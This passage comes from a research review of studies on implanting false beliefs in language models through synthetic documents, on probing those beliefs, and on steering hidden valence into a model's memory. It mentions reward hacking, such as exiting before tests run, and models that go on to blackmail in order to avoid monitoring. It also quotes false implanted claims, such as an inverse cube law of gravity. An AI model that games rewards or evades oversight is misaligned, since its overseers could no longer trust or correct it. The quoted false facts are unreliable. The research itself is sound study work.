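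The dilemmas that researchers use to study revealed preferences are hypothetical, so the model never has to live with its choice. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object to calling such choices "revealed" for this reason in *AI Revealed Preferences*. They had 20 models pick between two tasks and then start the one they picked. All 20 tended to avoid questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. With everything else equal, a model would pick the more comfortable question about 86% of the time. To test whether this contradicts what the models say about themselves, researchers could first ask them which of the two questions they would rather answer, and offer "no preference" as an option both then and when the models pick.

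## How deeply a trained-in claim enters a model's reasoning

When a model's word pairings conflict with its stated views, it is hard to tell which of them the model believes without knowing how beliefs work in a model. Models' existing beliefs are hard to study because nobody knows exactly which training texts produced them. Researchers can instead choose a false claim, train it into a model, and check what else changes.

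Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with 24 false claims. They use "belief depth" for the degree to which an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in its original training, and they look for three signs of it:

- **Generality:** the model uses the claim in related tasks, even when nobody mentions it.
- **Robustness:** the claim survives when the model examines it critically or someone argues against it.
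- **Internal representation:** the model's activations for the claim resemble its activations for true statements.

Generality covers much of the same ground as the premise and choice tests of integration.

### Three ways to implant a claim

The claims fall into four classes based on how badly they clash with what the model has already learned. "Cutoff" means the date when the model's original training text ends.

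| Class | Number of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 |
| Event after the cutoff | 5 | The US tariffs announced in April 2025 never took effect |

Slocum's team mostly worked with Llama 3.3 70B and implanted one claim at a time. They compared three methods.

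**Prompting** puts the claim in the model's context without changing its weights. A Claude model wrote 20 system prompts (instructions a model reads before the user's message), each written to make the claim sound as convincing as possible. The researchers kept the most effective one.

**Direct editing** changes a small part of the weights. The researchers used AlphaEdit, which is used to find the layer where the model seems to store a fact and adjust that layer so that the same subject leads to a different object. The model should then complete "the optimal temperature for cake baking is" with 450°F instead of 350°F.

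**Synthetic document finetuning** trains the model on invented documents from a world where the claim is true. For the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F, it works like this:

1. The researchers start with a description of that world, several paragraphs long. Its professional bakers preheat their ovens to 450°F, use frozen butter and add a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract.
2. A language model thinks up kinds of document that might exist there, such as textbooks and news articles, then writes many examples of each and revises them.
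3. The researchers finetune Llama on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Llama learns to predict the text, as it did in its original training, and never practises answering questions about cakes.

The documents average about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the model is trained on around 20 million tokens of text in which cakes are baked at 450°F.

### From documents to ovens

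Slocum's team then gave the model three kinds of problem where oven temperature matters. The first was a practical task, such as writing code for a smart oven or building a web page with a cake recipe. A model that uses the claim should set the oven to 450°F without anyone suggesting it.

In the second, the model answered questions about consequences of the claim, such as what safety rules a commercial bakery needs for high temperatures. In the third, it made a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation from a chain of guesses, of quantities such as a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. To get from the claim to the budget, the model has to work out that hotter ovens wear out sooner, so the bakery will spend more on repairs and replacements.

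Prompting and synthetic documents both led models to use the implanted claims on all three kinds of problem, though less reliably for egregious claims in the practical tasks. Direct editing with AlphaEdit mostly failed, possibly because the stories fit the method poorly. The researchers had to split each multi-paragraph story into single sentences, and they found that short sentences lost the context and long ones muddled the edit. So the failure does not show that direct editing installs a bare association while documents install a belief, even though AlphaEdit does little more than link a subject to an object.

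The success of the documents should also be interpreted cautiously, because the descriptions they came from included some of each claim's implications. A few of the 40,000 documents about hot ovens may well have discussed burns or worn-out equipment. If so, the model could have repeated a consequence it had read about without working it out.

### Mentioning a claim without using it

Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers dropped ambiguous answers. For the estimates, they told Claude to treat an answer about oven costs as ambiguous if it gave no distinguishing details, such as a temperature. An answer that raised the maintenance budget without giving such details would therefore not count, but one that mentioned 450°F and left the budget unchanged probably would.

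This matters because a model can mention a claim without reasoning from it. One of the subtle claims was that traders unconsciously favour prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. Slocum's team asked three versions of the model to estimate the yearly tuition revenue of graduate programmes combining psychology and finance in the northeastern United States:

- The prompted model cited the Fibonacci claim as a reason for interest in such programmes and arrived at $23 million.
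- The directly edited model ignored the claim and arrived at $23.4 million.
- The model trained on documents cited research from the invented world and arrived at $66 million.

The prompted model seems to mention the claim without reasoning from it, though one answer from each version isn't enough to establish what caused the differences. A much better test would compare the average of many estimates with and without the implanted claim.

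Finetuning can also make a model bring up a claim where it isn't relevant. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on a false account of how a drug for the nerve disease ALS won approval. When a user wanted help with a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson, the model wrote the drug's trial results into the story. Models also mentioned their implanted claim about equally often whether the researchers asked them to identify something true or something false that they had recently learned. An association behaves this way, since the topic triggers the claim whether or not the claim answers the question.

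The researchers reduced these intrusions by mixing in the ordinary web pages and by starting each invented document with a short tag, meant to teach the model to bring up the claim mainly after seeing the tag. But these changes can also make the claim less likely to affect the model's behavior where it should. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports early experiments in which models reliably stated an implanted belief when asked but often failed to show it in later tasks. That paper's researchers responded by removing both the tag and the ordinary text.

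A claim may need to be associated with the contexts where it applies in order to work as a belief. If a model has learned the right oven temperature but doesn't retrieve it while writing the oven's code, the code will be wrong.

### Claims under pressure

Prompting and training on synthetic documents instilled the false claim about equally well until someone questioned it. In one test, the researchers told both models "You were just finetuned on something false" and instructed them to answer from common sense and first principles. When asked about the 2022 Kansas vote, the prompted model correctly answered that voters had defeated the amendment, but the model trained on documents repeated that it had passed by 52% to 48%.

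The pattern was similar when models had to find the errors in a passage containing the claim or defend the claim against another model over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while models trained on documents mostly kept it, except for some of the egregious claims.

Longer reasoning made little difference. Slocum's team implanted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, which can reason before it answers, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. The model switched between the false version and the true one in at most 10% of its reasoning on any topic. In one example about baking cakes, it mentioned that 350°F is common advice but still settled on 450°F.

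There is decent evidence that models trained on documents are not simply pretending to believe the claims in them. A model that the researchers explicitly told to pretend also did well on direct questions, but it did much worse when they told it to scrutinise its reasoning or when a false answer would have caused someone real harm. In the harm test, the models trained on documents kept to subtle claims and claims about events before the cutoff more often than the pretending model did. However, *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that role-play and sensitivity to context remain concerns for implanted beliefs, because researchers have to check them with essentially the same methods as any other belief.

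Robustness is also an odd test of belief, because in the debate about people, resistance to argument counted as a sign of mere association. The quality of the arguments matters too. When the model debated Kansas, its opponent's main objection was that such a narrow vote could not have triggered an abortion ban immediately, which is a weak argument that the model was reasonable to resist.

Better evidence had more effect. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth, models became much less likely to stick to the implanted claim. But detailed search results supporting the false claim had a comparable effect on the original model, which had never learned it. The models may defer to whatever a search tool returns, so the result doesn't show that they weighed the evidence.

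### Using a claim and rejecting it

The model trained on the inverse cube law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems. When the researchers asked it to critique a text stating the same law, it identified the law as false.

One explanation is that the inverse square law may have stayed in the weights alongside the inverse cube law after training on the documents, with a physics problem bringing up the new law and a request to find mistakes bringing up the old one. The request also prompts the model to look for errors, and a wrong exponent in a famous equation is easy to spot. Either way, simply saying that the model believes or doesn't believe the inverse cube law would be misleading.

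A model can rely on a claim from its prompt throughout a coding task, then stop using it when the user tells the model to be sceptical. This resembles supposing something for the sake of argument, where a person can use a claim as a premise without believing it. A chess player, for example, can work out ten consequences of a move without thinking that anyone will make it.

Slocum's team trained a probe to separate true from false statements on general topics, then applied it to the implanted claims. Except for the most egregious claims, the probe usually classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false, whether the claim was implanted by prompting or by training on documents. Yet models often abandoned the prompted claims when challenged.

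Stricter probes could tell most implanted falsehoods from truths. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, then trained probes on these and 20 untouched topics, holding out one topic at a time for testing. The probes failed to identify any of the false claims about events after the training cutoff and three of the five about events before it, but they identified most of the others.

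However, a model may still believe a claim that a probe can distinguish from true ones. The probe partly detected a contrast between the normal and the surprising, and the invented documents used words for surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do. It also responded to hypothetical scenarios, which is more worrying because a model might store an implanted claim as something like a hypothetical.

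Here is how the three methods compare:

| Method | Use in related tasks | Survival under challenge | Ordinary truth probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Usually | Often collapses | Usually reads as true |
| Direct editing | Rarely | Poor | Poor |
| Synthetic documents | Usually | Usually, but egregious claims are fragile | Usually reads as true |

Suppose a model's word list links Belmor with dishonesty, but its answer to a direct question contradicts this. These results show that the inconsistency is not enough to rule out a belief, because a claim trained in through 40,000 factual-looking documents can produce the same kind of inconsistency. It would be more informative to test which tasks the link affects, and whether it affects them in the direction that reasoning from it would predict.

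### Spread to neighbouring claims

If a model came to believe that astronomers had found a new dwarf planet, it should also think it more likely that schools had updated their science lessons. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* uses probes to test for this kind of spread in two small Llama 3 models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. The models were finetuned on documents about cake baking, a new dwarf planet, or a world where the answers to sums depend on location.

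For each claim, the study used 20 consequences, which are statements that the claim makes more likely, and 20 negations of such consequences. The probe scored each statement from 0 (false) to 1 (true). The last column below shows the change in score for the consequences minus the change for the negations.

| Claim and model | Score for the claim itself | Change for consequences | Change for negations | Difference |
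|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cakes, 3B | 0.27 → 0.80 | +0.27 | −0.06 | +0.33 |
| Cakes, 8B | 0.09 → 0.47 | −0.02 | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| Planet, 3B | 0.94 → 0.99 | +0.05 | 0.00 | +0.05 |
| Planet, 8B | 0.85 → 0.94 | −0.06 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Sums, 3B | 0.68 → 0.89 | +0.10 | −0.22 | +0.32 |
| Sums, 8B | 0.40 → 0.94 | +0.16 | −0.26 | +0.42 |

This version of the logic test is useful because it includes negations. "School curricula have been updated" and "school curricula have not been updated" share nearly all their words, so an association alone between planets and schools should move both scores in the same direction. In three of the six cases, the scores clearly diverged, as they should if the new claim had changed what the model treated as true.

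The scores for the claims themselves offer a simpler explanation than the study's suggestion that the larger model resists such ripple effects. After training, the 8B model's score for the cake claim was only 0.47, so the probe placed it slightly closer to false than true, and there was little reason for its consequences to become more likely. The planet claim already had a high score in both models, so they had little left to learn. In all three cases where a claim rose by more than 0.2 and ended well above 0.5, the difference was at least 0.32. Six cases are too few to confirm this explanation, but it fits them all without assuming anything about model size.

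The scores are only rough measures of belief. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1, but before training, the 3B model averaged 0.82 for the consequences of the planet claim and 0.38 for their negations. Its scores for unrelated statements also shifted after training, so some of the changes may have been indiscriminate. Subtracting the negations' scores removes a shift that affects both sets equally, but not every distortion.

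Training on false claims also reduced the gap between the probe's average scores for obvious truths and obvious falsehoods. In the 8B model, the gap fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. The study attributes this to the falsehoods, because training on ordinary dialogue did not reduce the gap. But training on correct maths problems reduced it to 0.75, so unfamiliar material may be enough to shrink it.

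### When a new claim meets an old association

An implanted belief can pass most of these tests and still fail to displace an older association. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found this with reward hacking, earning the reward for a task without doing the task properly. A model might make a program exit before the tests on its code can run.

Models that learn to reward hack sometimes start misbehaving in unrelated situations, such as blackmailing someone to avoid monitoring. Telling the model in its training prompts that hacking is acceptable can largely prevent this. The usual explanation is that the model already associates hacking with bad behaviour, so learning to hack makes it behave badly in general unless something breaks that association.

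Jose and Stastny tried to prevent a model from becoming misaligned when it learned to reward hack. They first finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to expose weaknesses in training tasks. The model then described hacking favourably, applied this view in related contexts and defended it in debate. But when they trained it to hack, its misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents. Adding the usual prompt to the original model kept misalignment about as low as in models that never learned to hack.

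Documents could change the effect of later training when they created a new association. After Jose and Stastny trained a model on text linking reward hacking with particular ethical stances, learning to hack made the model express those stances. They suggest that the documents defending hacking backfired by strengthening the existing link between hacking and misalignment, much as practising saying "no" to a stereotype strengthened the stereotype in people.

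That is a reasonable guess, but the documents also sped up hacking. Nearly every run was hacking after 10 to 15 of the 24 training steps, so these models may have had more time to learn whatever causes the misbehaviour. Comparing models after the same number of steps spent hacking would help test this. The extra time would not account for the main result, though, because the favourable view gave the model no visible protection when it mattered.

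Implanted opinions may also behave differently from implanted facts. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed models' sentiment on closely related questions but not their behaviour on later tasks. Training on liberal or conservative conversations did affect a later task, a test of gender bias. The claims Slocum implanted were all factual, so their success is weak evidence that an implanted value judgement would guide behaviour equally well.

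### Can repetition produce a belief?

Most of what makes synthetic documents effective seems likely to create a strong association. Slocum and colleagues found that belief in a claim usually emerged after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. The documents worked much better when they stated the claim directly and stayed consistent with the invented world. It made little difference whether they cited famous institutions, fictional ones or none.

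The researchers put a notice at the top of every document explaining that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice reduced how strongly models adopted the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones, even though models easily recognised the documents as false when asked about them.

This looks like a co-occurrence effect, in which the model learned the pairing but not what the notice implied about it. But the notice is a less direct test than "Ibbonif is not cruel". It was short and came before hundreds of words that presented the claim as true, and a model learning to predict those words has to learn the claim whatever the notice implies. Framing did make a difference when the researchers trained a model on conversations with an instruction to pretend that the claim was true. After they removed the instruction, the model no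 longer showed the belief.

Repetition alone also gave a shallower result. With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as varied documents on direct questions, but varied documents did much better when the model had to use the claim in tasks or estimates. A model can learn to repeat the 450°F figure from the same few paragraphs, but training on recipes, equipment manuals and news reports that include it creates more ways to connect the figure with the rest of what the model has learned.

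Co-occurrence may help models learn to tell truth from falsehood. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a very small model on text where true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false with false. The model first memorised individual facts. It later developed a direction in its activations that separated true statements from false ones, because whether earlier statements were true helped predict what came next. They found a similar pattern in ordinary pretrained models.

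If large models learn about truth partly in this way, they might treat a claim as true because it appears among true statements. Researchers could test this by placing the same false claim among true statements in one set of training documents and among false statements in another, with the same number of mentions in each. A stronger belief after training on the first set would show that the surrounding statements matter.

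This would not make the resulting belief a mere association. Mandelbaum argues that in people, learning by repeated pairing can still produce a full proposition, and pairing alone can't easily explain why consequences and negations moved apart in the probing study. The same applies to what models learn about social groups. Novels, news stories, jokes and arguments all link groups with traits, and this kind of variety made implanted claims more useful in reasoning. A stereotype learned from co-occurrence could therefore already be a premise in the model's reasoning by the time anyone tests for it.

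## Attaching valence to a neutral label and watching later choices

A model trained on 40,000 documents about hot ovens has learned facts about ovens, and those facts could explain any change in its behaviour. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tried to rule out this explanation by attaching a good or bad valence to a meaningless label. They then checked whether the model favoured that label when it had to choose.

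Their experiment resembles conditioned place preference, a standard method in animal research. In some sessions, researchers inject a rat with a drug and put it in one compartment of a box. In others, they inject it with salt water and put it in a second compartment. Later, they let the rat move freely between the two. They infer that the drug was rewarding if the rat spends more time on the drug side, and unpleasant if it avoids that side. Because the drug has worn off by then, the preference must come from something the rat has retained about the place.

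In the version for models, labels such as "Zone W6" and "Zone H0" replace the compartments, and steering replaces the drug. One difference is that the rat's brain changes in ways that can last for weeks, while the model's weights stay the same and anything it retains is lost when the conversation ends.

### Building the valence direction

To get a direction to steer along, Berg and Kaiser had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 56 short first-person passages for each of four pleasant states (contentment, absorption in a task, relief and serenity) and four unpleasant ones (distress, frustration, weariness and dread), plus 96 neutral passages. Most convey the state through a scene. In one about contentment, soup has been simmering for an hour and the narrator has nowhere to be before dark. In one about distress, an inbox holds 847 messages and more keep arriving.

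The direction comes from three steps:

1. Run each passage through the model and average its activations at the middle layer.
2. Average the results for the 224 pleasant passages, do the same for the 224 unpleasant ones, and subtract the second average from the first.
3. Find the ten directions along which the neutral passages differ most from one another, and remove them from the result, since differences among neutral passages should have little to do with valence.

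In symbols, the valence direction is

v = (I − UᵀU)(h₊ − h₋)

where h₊ and h₋ are the averages for pleasant and unpleasant passages, the rows of U are the ten neutral directions, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged.

The dose, d, sets how much of this direction the researchers add. A dose of 1 is full positive steering, −1 is equally strong steering the other way, and 0 is no steering. For each model, they set full strength at roughly the most steering it could take while still writing coherent text. This was 30% of the typical size of the activations in four of the seven models, and ranged from 15% to 70% in the others.

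The direction may capture calm versus tense as well as good versus bad. Three of the four pleasant states are calm (contentment, relief and serenity), and three of the four unpleasant ones are tense (distress, frustration and dread). The steered output of OLMo-2-32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, is consistent with this. The model described a "serene" forest walk under positive steering and repeatedly mentioned tension in the air under negative steering. A direction built from excitement and sadness would help show how much of the effect depends on calmness.

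Two other papers give more general reasons for caution. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths, so a direction need not correspond to one concept. In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) found that models process negative valence in earlier layers than positive valence, so one vector at the middle layer may not capture both equally well.

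### Choosing between two zones

Each session uses two labels drawn from a set of twelve, and the researchers randomly pick one to be the steered zone. Over twelve turns, six for each zone, they tell the model which zone it is in and ask it to describe its "present experience here". They steer the model only during the turns about the steered zone. Finally, with steering off, they ask the model which zone it would like to continue in.

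The outcome is the choice margin:

m = log p(steered zone) − log p(other zone)

Here p is the probability the model gives each label as its answer, and the logarithms are natural. A positive margin means the model gives the steered zone the higher probability. If it gives the steered zone a probability of 0.75 and the other zone 0.25, the margin is log(0.75/0.25), or 1.10. If the probabilities are equal, the margin is 0.

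A model might prefer "W6" to "H0" for reasons unrelated to steering. The label for the steered zone is chosen at random, so such preferences cancel out over many sessions.

### Separating the words from the cache

Steering changed what the models wrote, and that text alone could explain their choices. In one session with full negative steering, OLMo called Zone N1 "downright terrifying" and described feeling watched there. It described the other zone, W6, as full of music, laughter and the smell of good food, then chose W6, as a reader given only the transcript probably would too.

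To measure the effect of the words, Berg and Kaiser ran each finished transcript through the model again with steering off throughout. This produced a new KV cache, which stored the results of reading the words but no direct trace of the steering. They then compared the model's choice using this cache with its choice using the original one.

Suppose that a session with positive steering gave these results:

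| Cache | Steered zone | Other zone | Choice margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, from writing under steering | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.10 |
| Rebuilt from the same words without steering | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

If the model had no initial preference between the labels, the words account for 0.41 of the margin. The remaining 0.69 must come from the cache, since the words are identical in both rows. This doubles the odds of choosing the steered zone, from 1.5:1 to 3:1.

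In 300 real sessions with OLMo, both effects grew with the dose. The rebuilt cache still produced a preference for the zone with the more pleasant description, and the original cache generally strengthened that preference.

This comparison has a weakness, which is that steering also produced the words. The extra effect might depend on the two matching, for example if the model prefers a zone whose pleasant description comes with a pleasant internal state. So the researchers ran a second experiment in which steering had no influence on the text:

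1. The model describes both zones with steering off.
2. The researchers process the finished transcript again and steer only at the words that belong to the steered zone's turns.
3. They switch steering off and ask for the choice.
4. They subtract the margin from the same transcript processed with no steering at all.

Every dose now uses the same words. Over 160 sessions, OLMo's margin still rose steadily with the dose, by about as much as the cache effect in the first experiment. When Berg and Kaiser compared the two designs on matched sessions, the estimates differed detectably in only three of the seven models, by 11% to 16%.

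The paper includes one of these fixed-text sessions in full. OLMo had described W6 as warm and cosy and H0 as clinical, so it already preferred W6, by a margin of 1.78. Full positive steering on the W6 turns raised the margin to 3.53 and W6's probability from about 86% to 97%, but the model picked W6 with or without steering.

Another version omitted the descriptions. The prompt stated six times that the model was in the zone, each time with an empty reply. Steering during these turns still affected the choice, and in six of the seven models it had a larger effect than any of 24 random directions. This makes it unlikely that steering works only by making an ambiguous description seem more pleasant, since the prompt contained only the label and a few words around it.

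A KV cache holds two sets of numbers for each token. The "keys" help determine how strongly the model attends to that token later, and the "values" (which here have nothing to do with good and bad) are the information it then takes from the token. Berg and Kaiser also tested which set produces the effect by combining steered keys with unsteered values, and the reverse. Keys accounted for most of the effect in Llama 3.1 8B and values for most of it in Qwen3-14B, while both contributed in OLMo. Models that make similar choices may therefore do so through different mechanisms.

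### Is it really valence?

Adding any large vector to a model's activations might disturb its later choices, so the main control was a set of random vectors of the same strength, eight in the first experiment and 24 in the second. For OLMo, the random vectors' effects were much smaller and centred near zero.

When the researchers rebuilt the cache with steering of the opposite sign, they could reverse the model's preference, even when the words described the steered zone as the nicer one. The strength of the steering also mattered, but in the three models where they tried weaker steering, they could still detect an effect at one thirty-second of full strength. For OLMo and Qwen3-14B, that is less than 1% of the typical size of the activations. This is some reassurance about Hewitt's warning, because a vector that did unrelated things at different strengths would be unlikely to push the choice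 in a consistent direction over such a wide range.

One weakness of random directions as a comparison is that they usually mean nothing to the model. Berg and Kaiser therefore built three more directions by the same method as the valence direction, for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small, and fast versus slow. In the models that showed the valence effect, these directions affected choice less. Some of them also moved the choice the same way whether the researchers added or subtracted them, which looks like a general reaction to being steered.

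The three concepts were not equally strong controls in every model. To check that the directions worked, the researchers steered each model while asking it to describe its surroundings with one of two words. In OLMo, steering towards "large" raised the margin for that word by 4.09, but steering towards "indoor" raised the margin for "indoor" by only 0.68. In Mistral-Small-24B, steering towards "indoor" made the model less likely to say it. If a direction barely changes how a model describes a room, its failure to change the model's choices is weak evidence that meaningful directions in general don't affect them. The control still has some value because the fast–slow direction worked much better in OLMo, shifting its answers by more than 2 each way.

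Five of the seven models showed a robust effect from the cache: OLMo-2-32B, Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-14B, Mistral-Small-24B and Llama 3.1 8B. Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B did not. Gemma-3-27B chose the steered zone less often as the dose grew, whichever way the researchers steered, and random directions also affected it strongly. Given these strong reactions, the dose was hardly too weak, even though its full strength was the lowest of the seven. Qwen3-32B showed a larger effect than any random direction did when the turns contained only bare labels, so the effect may be fragile rather than absent. Model size doesn't explain the pattern, since the effect was clear in the smallest model and in two of the three with 32 billion parameters.

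### Continuing and avoiding

Positive steering might only make the model more likely to produce a label, so that it chooses the steered zone without representing it as better. To test this, Berg and Kaiser kept the text and steering the same but asked which zone the model would avoid. If positive steering only made the label more likely, the model should also name that zone more often as the one to avoid.

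Instead, the effect reversed in every model that had shown it under the original question. Positive steering made these models less likely to say they would avoid the steered zone, and the effect was considerably larger than before in OLMo and Qwen2.5-32B.

The researchers also use the two questions to get a cleaner measure, subtracting the "avoid" margin from the "continue" margin and halving the result. If steering raises the "continue" margin by 1.0 and lowers the "avoid" margin by 0.8, the combined effect is (1.0 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9. If steering raises both margins by 0.5 because it makes the label more prominent, the combined effect is 0.

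This is the study's best evidence of integration. The same valence pushed the answer in opposite directions depending on what the user asked, as expected if the model was using the valence to answer the question. But "continue" is a fairly pleasant word and "avoid" an unpleasant one, so a model could produce the same result by a simpler process, matching the pleasant label with the pleasant word, as GPT-4 did when it sorted adjectives.

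A small change to the question could rule this out. Suppose the user says, "Name one of the zones. You will continue in the other." This wording contains no unpleasant word to match with the unpleasant zone. A model that uses the valence to choose should still name the unpleasant zone, while a model that only matches words and labels would have no basis for favoring it.

### What the model remembers about a zone

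Steering might also change a model's choice by corrupting its memory of what it wrote. Berg and Kaiser tested this by asking the models to repeat word for word the first passage about a zone. They scored each answer by how many characters would have to change to turn it into the original. Some models, especially Qwen2.5-32B, repeated a later passage instead, so they also scored each answer against whichever of the six passages it matched best.

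In five of the models, recall of the text stayed high and roughly constant as the dose increased. At high doses it got worse in Gemma, whose choices were erratic anyway, and in Mistral, which had shown the valence effect. Poorer recall may therefore partly explain the effect in Mistral.

The researchers conclude that the cache holds separate memories of what the passage was about and of its emotional tone. They compare this to patients with damage to particular brain areas, who can lose either their emotional reaction to something or their knowledge of what happened while keeping the other.

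The recall test is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because a model can copy a sentence exactly without using much of its meaning. High scores show that the exact words were still available, but the model might have understood them differently. For example, "The silence is profound" can describe a peaceful room or a frightening one. Asking the model whether the silence had been peaceful would better test whether the two memories are separate. It would also show whether the valence had affected the model's stated beliefs about the zone.

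### When someone else made the visit

If steering leaves the model with something like a memory of feeling good in W6, the effect should depend on whether the model itself was the visitor. Berg and Kaiser tested this with an invented visitor named Maya. They steered the model while it processed passages about either its own visits or Maya's, then asked it to choose a zone for itself.

The table shows the effect of steering Maya's visits divided by the effect of steering the model's own visits, using the combined measure. A ratio of 1 means the two effects were equal.

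| Test | OLMo-2-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate conversations, asked where to stay or leave | 1.08 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| Separate conversations, told it will be sent to one of the zones | 1.11 | 1.20 | 0.69 |
| Both visitors in one conversation, asked where to stay or leave | 0.88 | 0.80 | – |

Most of the ratios are close to 1. When both visitors appeared in the same conversation, the model's own visits affected its choice somewhat more, but Maya's visits still had at least 80% as much effect.

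In the shared conversations, Berg and Kaiser also had the model predict where Maya would go and where Sam, who had never visited either zone, would go. The model can't base its prediction for Sam on how his visit went, so if valence affects that prediction, the model must be associating it with the zone or the label rather than with one visitor's history. Berg and Kaiser conclude from these experiments that choice largely followed the valence attached to a zone, regardless of whose visit they had steered.

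We would expect this if the model had come to believe that W6 is a pleasant place, because a pleasant place is pleasant for Maya and Sam too. But a bare link between "W6" and "good" would also have the same effect no matter who was visiting. The results count against a purely personal memory, but they don't help decide between a belief about the zone and an association with its name.

They also make it harder to call the steered state the model's own. Steering during a passage about Maya could give the model a favourable impression of the place, as a pleasant story about Maya's holiday there would.

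### When the link appears in training

The Allen Institute has released versions of OLMo from several stages of training, so Berg and Kaiser could check when valence began to influence the model's choices. They tested the base model, the model after supervised finetuning on examples of good answers, the model after direct preference optimisation, and the final version, after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. They gave all four the same transcripts, which the final version had generated under steering.

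The cache had almost no effect on the base model's choices. The effect was still small after supervised finetuning, grew mostly during preference optimisation, and shrank slightly after the last stage. The valence direction hardly changed. When the researchers built it separately for each version, the cosine similarity between any two was above 0.995 (1 means exactly the same direction). So the base model already had a representation of valence, and later training seems to have connected it to choice.

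Preference optimisation could plausibly do this, because a model learning to favour some replies over others may also learn to associate the preferred ones with pleasant representations. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found that, in a different model, the same kind of training can raise an internal signal of how well things are going when the model does what the training rewarded.

A more mundane explanation is that the base model may not have treated the final prompt as a request to choose based on what came before. It barely reacted even when the transcript openly described one zone as terrifying and the other as delightful, and the effect of the words followed the same pattern as the effect of the cache. Preference optimisation may have taught OLMo to choose sensibly between options in general, and hidden valence then became one more thing that could affect the choice.

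It would help to ask the base model a factual question, such as which zone has the fireplace. If it answered correctly but its choices still didn't depend on which zone was terrifying, the lack of a valence effect would be much more interesting.

### Removing the steering

In the last experiment, OLMo could control the steering. After two ordinary turns and two steered ones, the researchers told it that the "adjustment" was over and gave it three tools. One applied the adjustment to its next reply, one cleared any adjustment, and one only recorded a note. They didn't tell the model what the adjustment did. Eight more rounds followed, and from the second one on, the researchers resumed the steering unless the model used a tool to change it.

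OLMo cleared full negative steering on about 35% of the turns when it was active, and half-strength negative steering on about 21%. It cleared positive steering on 4% to 5% of turns and random directions on about 7%. It applied positive steering to itself at the first opportunity in only 13.5% of conversations, compared with 10% when it had not been steered, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.35).

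The difference between negative and random steering is large, but this experiment separates things less carefully than the others. Steering was on while the model decided whether to use the tool, and its earlier replies stayed in the conversation. Negative steering may have made OLMo write as if something was wrong, and "reset" is a natural response to that. Giving the tools neutral names and keeping the visible text fixed would address both problems. *The Pain Axis* (2026), which Berg co-wrote, found that steered models pressed a relief button again far less often when it removed the steering than when it did nothing.

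In one conversation, OLMo wrote that it had no personal experiences and cleared the negative steering in the same reply. Berg and Kaiser argue that the models meet several of the criteria researchers use to identify valence in animals, since the steering affects their choices and OLMo acts to escape it. They say their results leave open whether any experience accompanies the steering, and they don't treat OLMo's action or its denial as proof of what it feels.

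### Evidence and inference

These experiments mostly address the choice test, one of the three tests of integration. Hidden valence affected which zone the models picked, in proportion to its strength, and the effect reversed when the question was reversed. But the choices were between meaningless labels, with nothing at stake. A margin of 1 or 2 might matter little if one zone had something the user needed. Berg and Kaiser suggest testing choices between real tasks and outcomes next.

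The experiment did not include a logic test, so we don't know whether the valence would respond to evidence. A test could tell the model the truth, which is that an operator altered its processing during the turns about W6 and that the alteration had nothing to do with the zone. A reasonable believer would then stop counting the alteration for or against W6. People often fail at something similar when they try to ignore the face in the Affect Misattribution Procedure. If the model's preference persisted after the explanation, it would look more like that kind of spillover than a belief about the zone.

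The premise test would need at least one more step between the valence and the answer. Predicting Sam's choice comes close, but the model can do that by picking the zone that seems good. If the user adds that Sam always hates the places the model likes, a model that could use the valence as a premise should predict that Sam will avoid the pleasant zone. If it still predicts that Sam will go there, the valence is affecting its answer without serving as a premise.

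The valence also came from the researchers, who added it to the activations whenever the zone came up. In a model that has learned to associate Belmor with cruelty, any such change has to come from the model's own weights when the name appears. The effects at very low doses suggest that even a slight change could influence a choice. But none of these experiments measured how far an ordinary name or group label shifts a model's activations along the valence direction, so we can't say whether associations learned from text are strong enough to influence choices in the same way.

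## Whether internal value signals track evaluation or content

In the zone experiments, the researchers knew roughly what their direction represented because they had built it from pleasant and unpleasant passages. A signal that a model produces by itself is harder to interpret. A probe that correctly predicts which tasks a model will choose may have found a representation of how much the model favours each task. But if the model nearly always picks coding over advertising copy, the probe may just be detecting whether a task involves coding.

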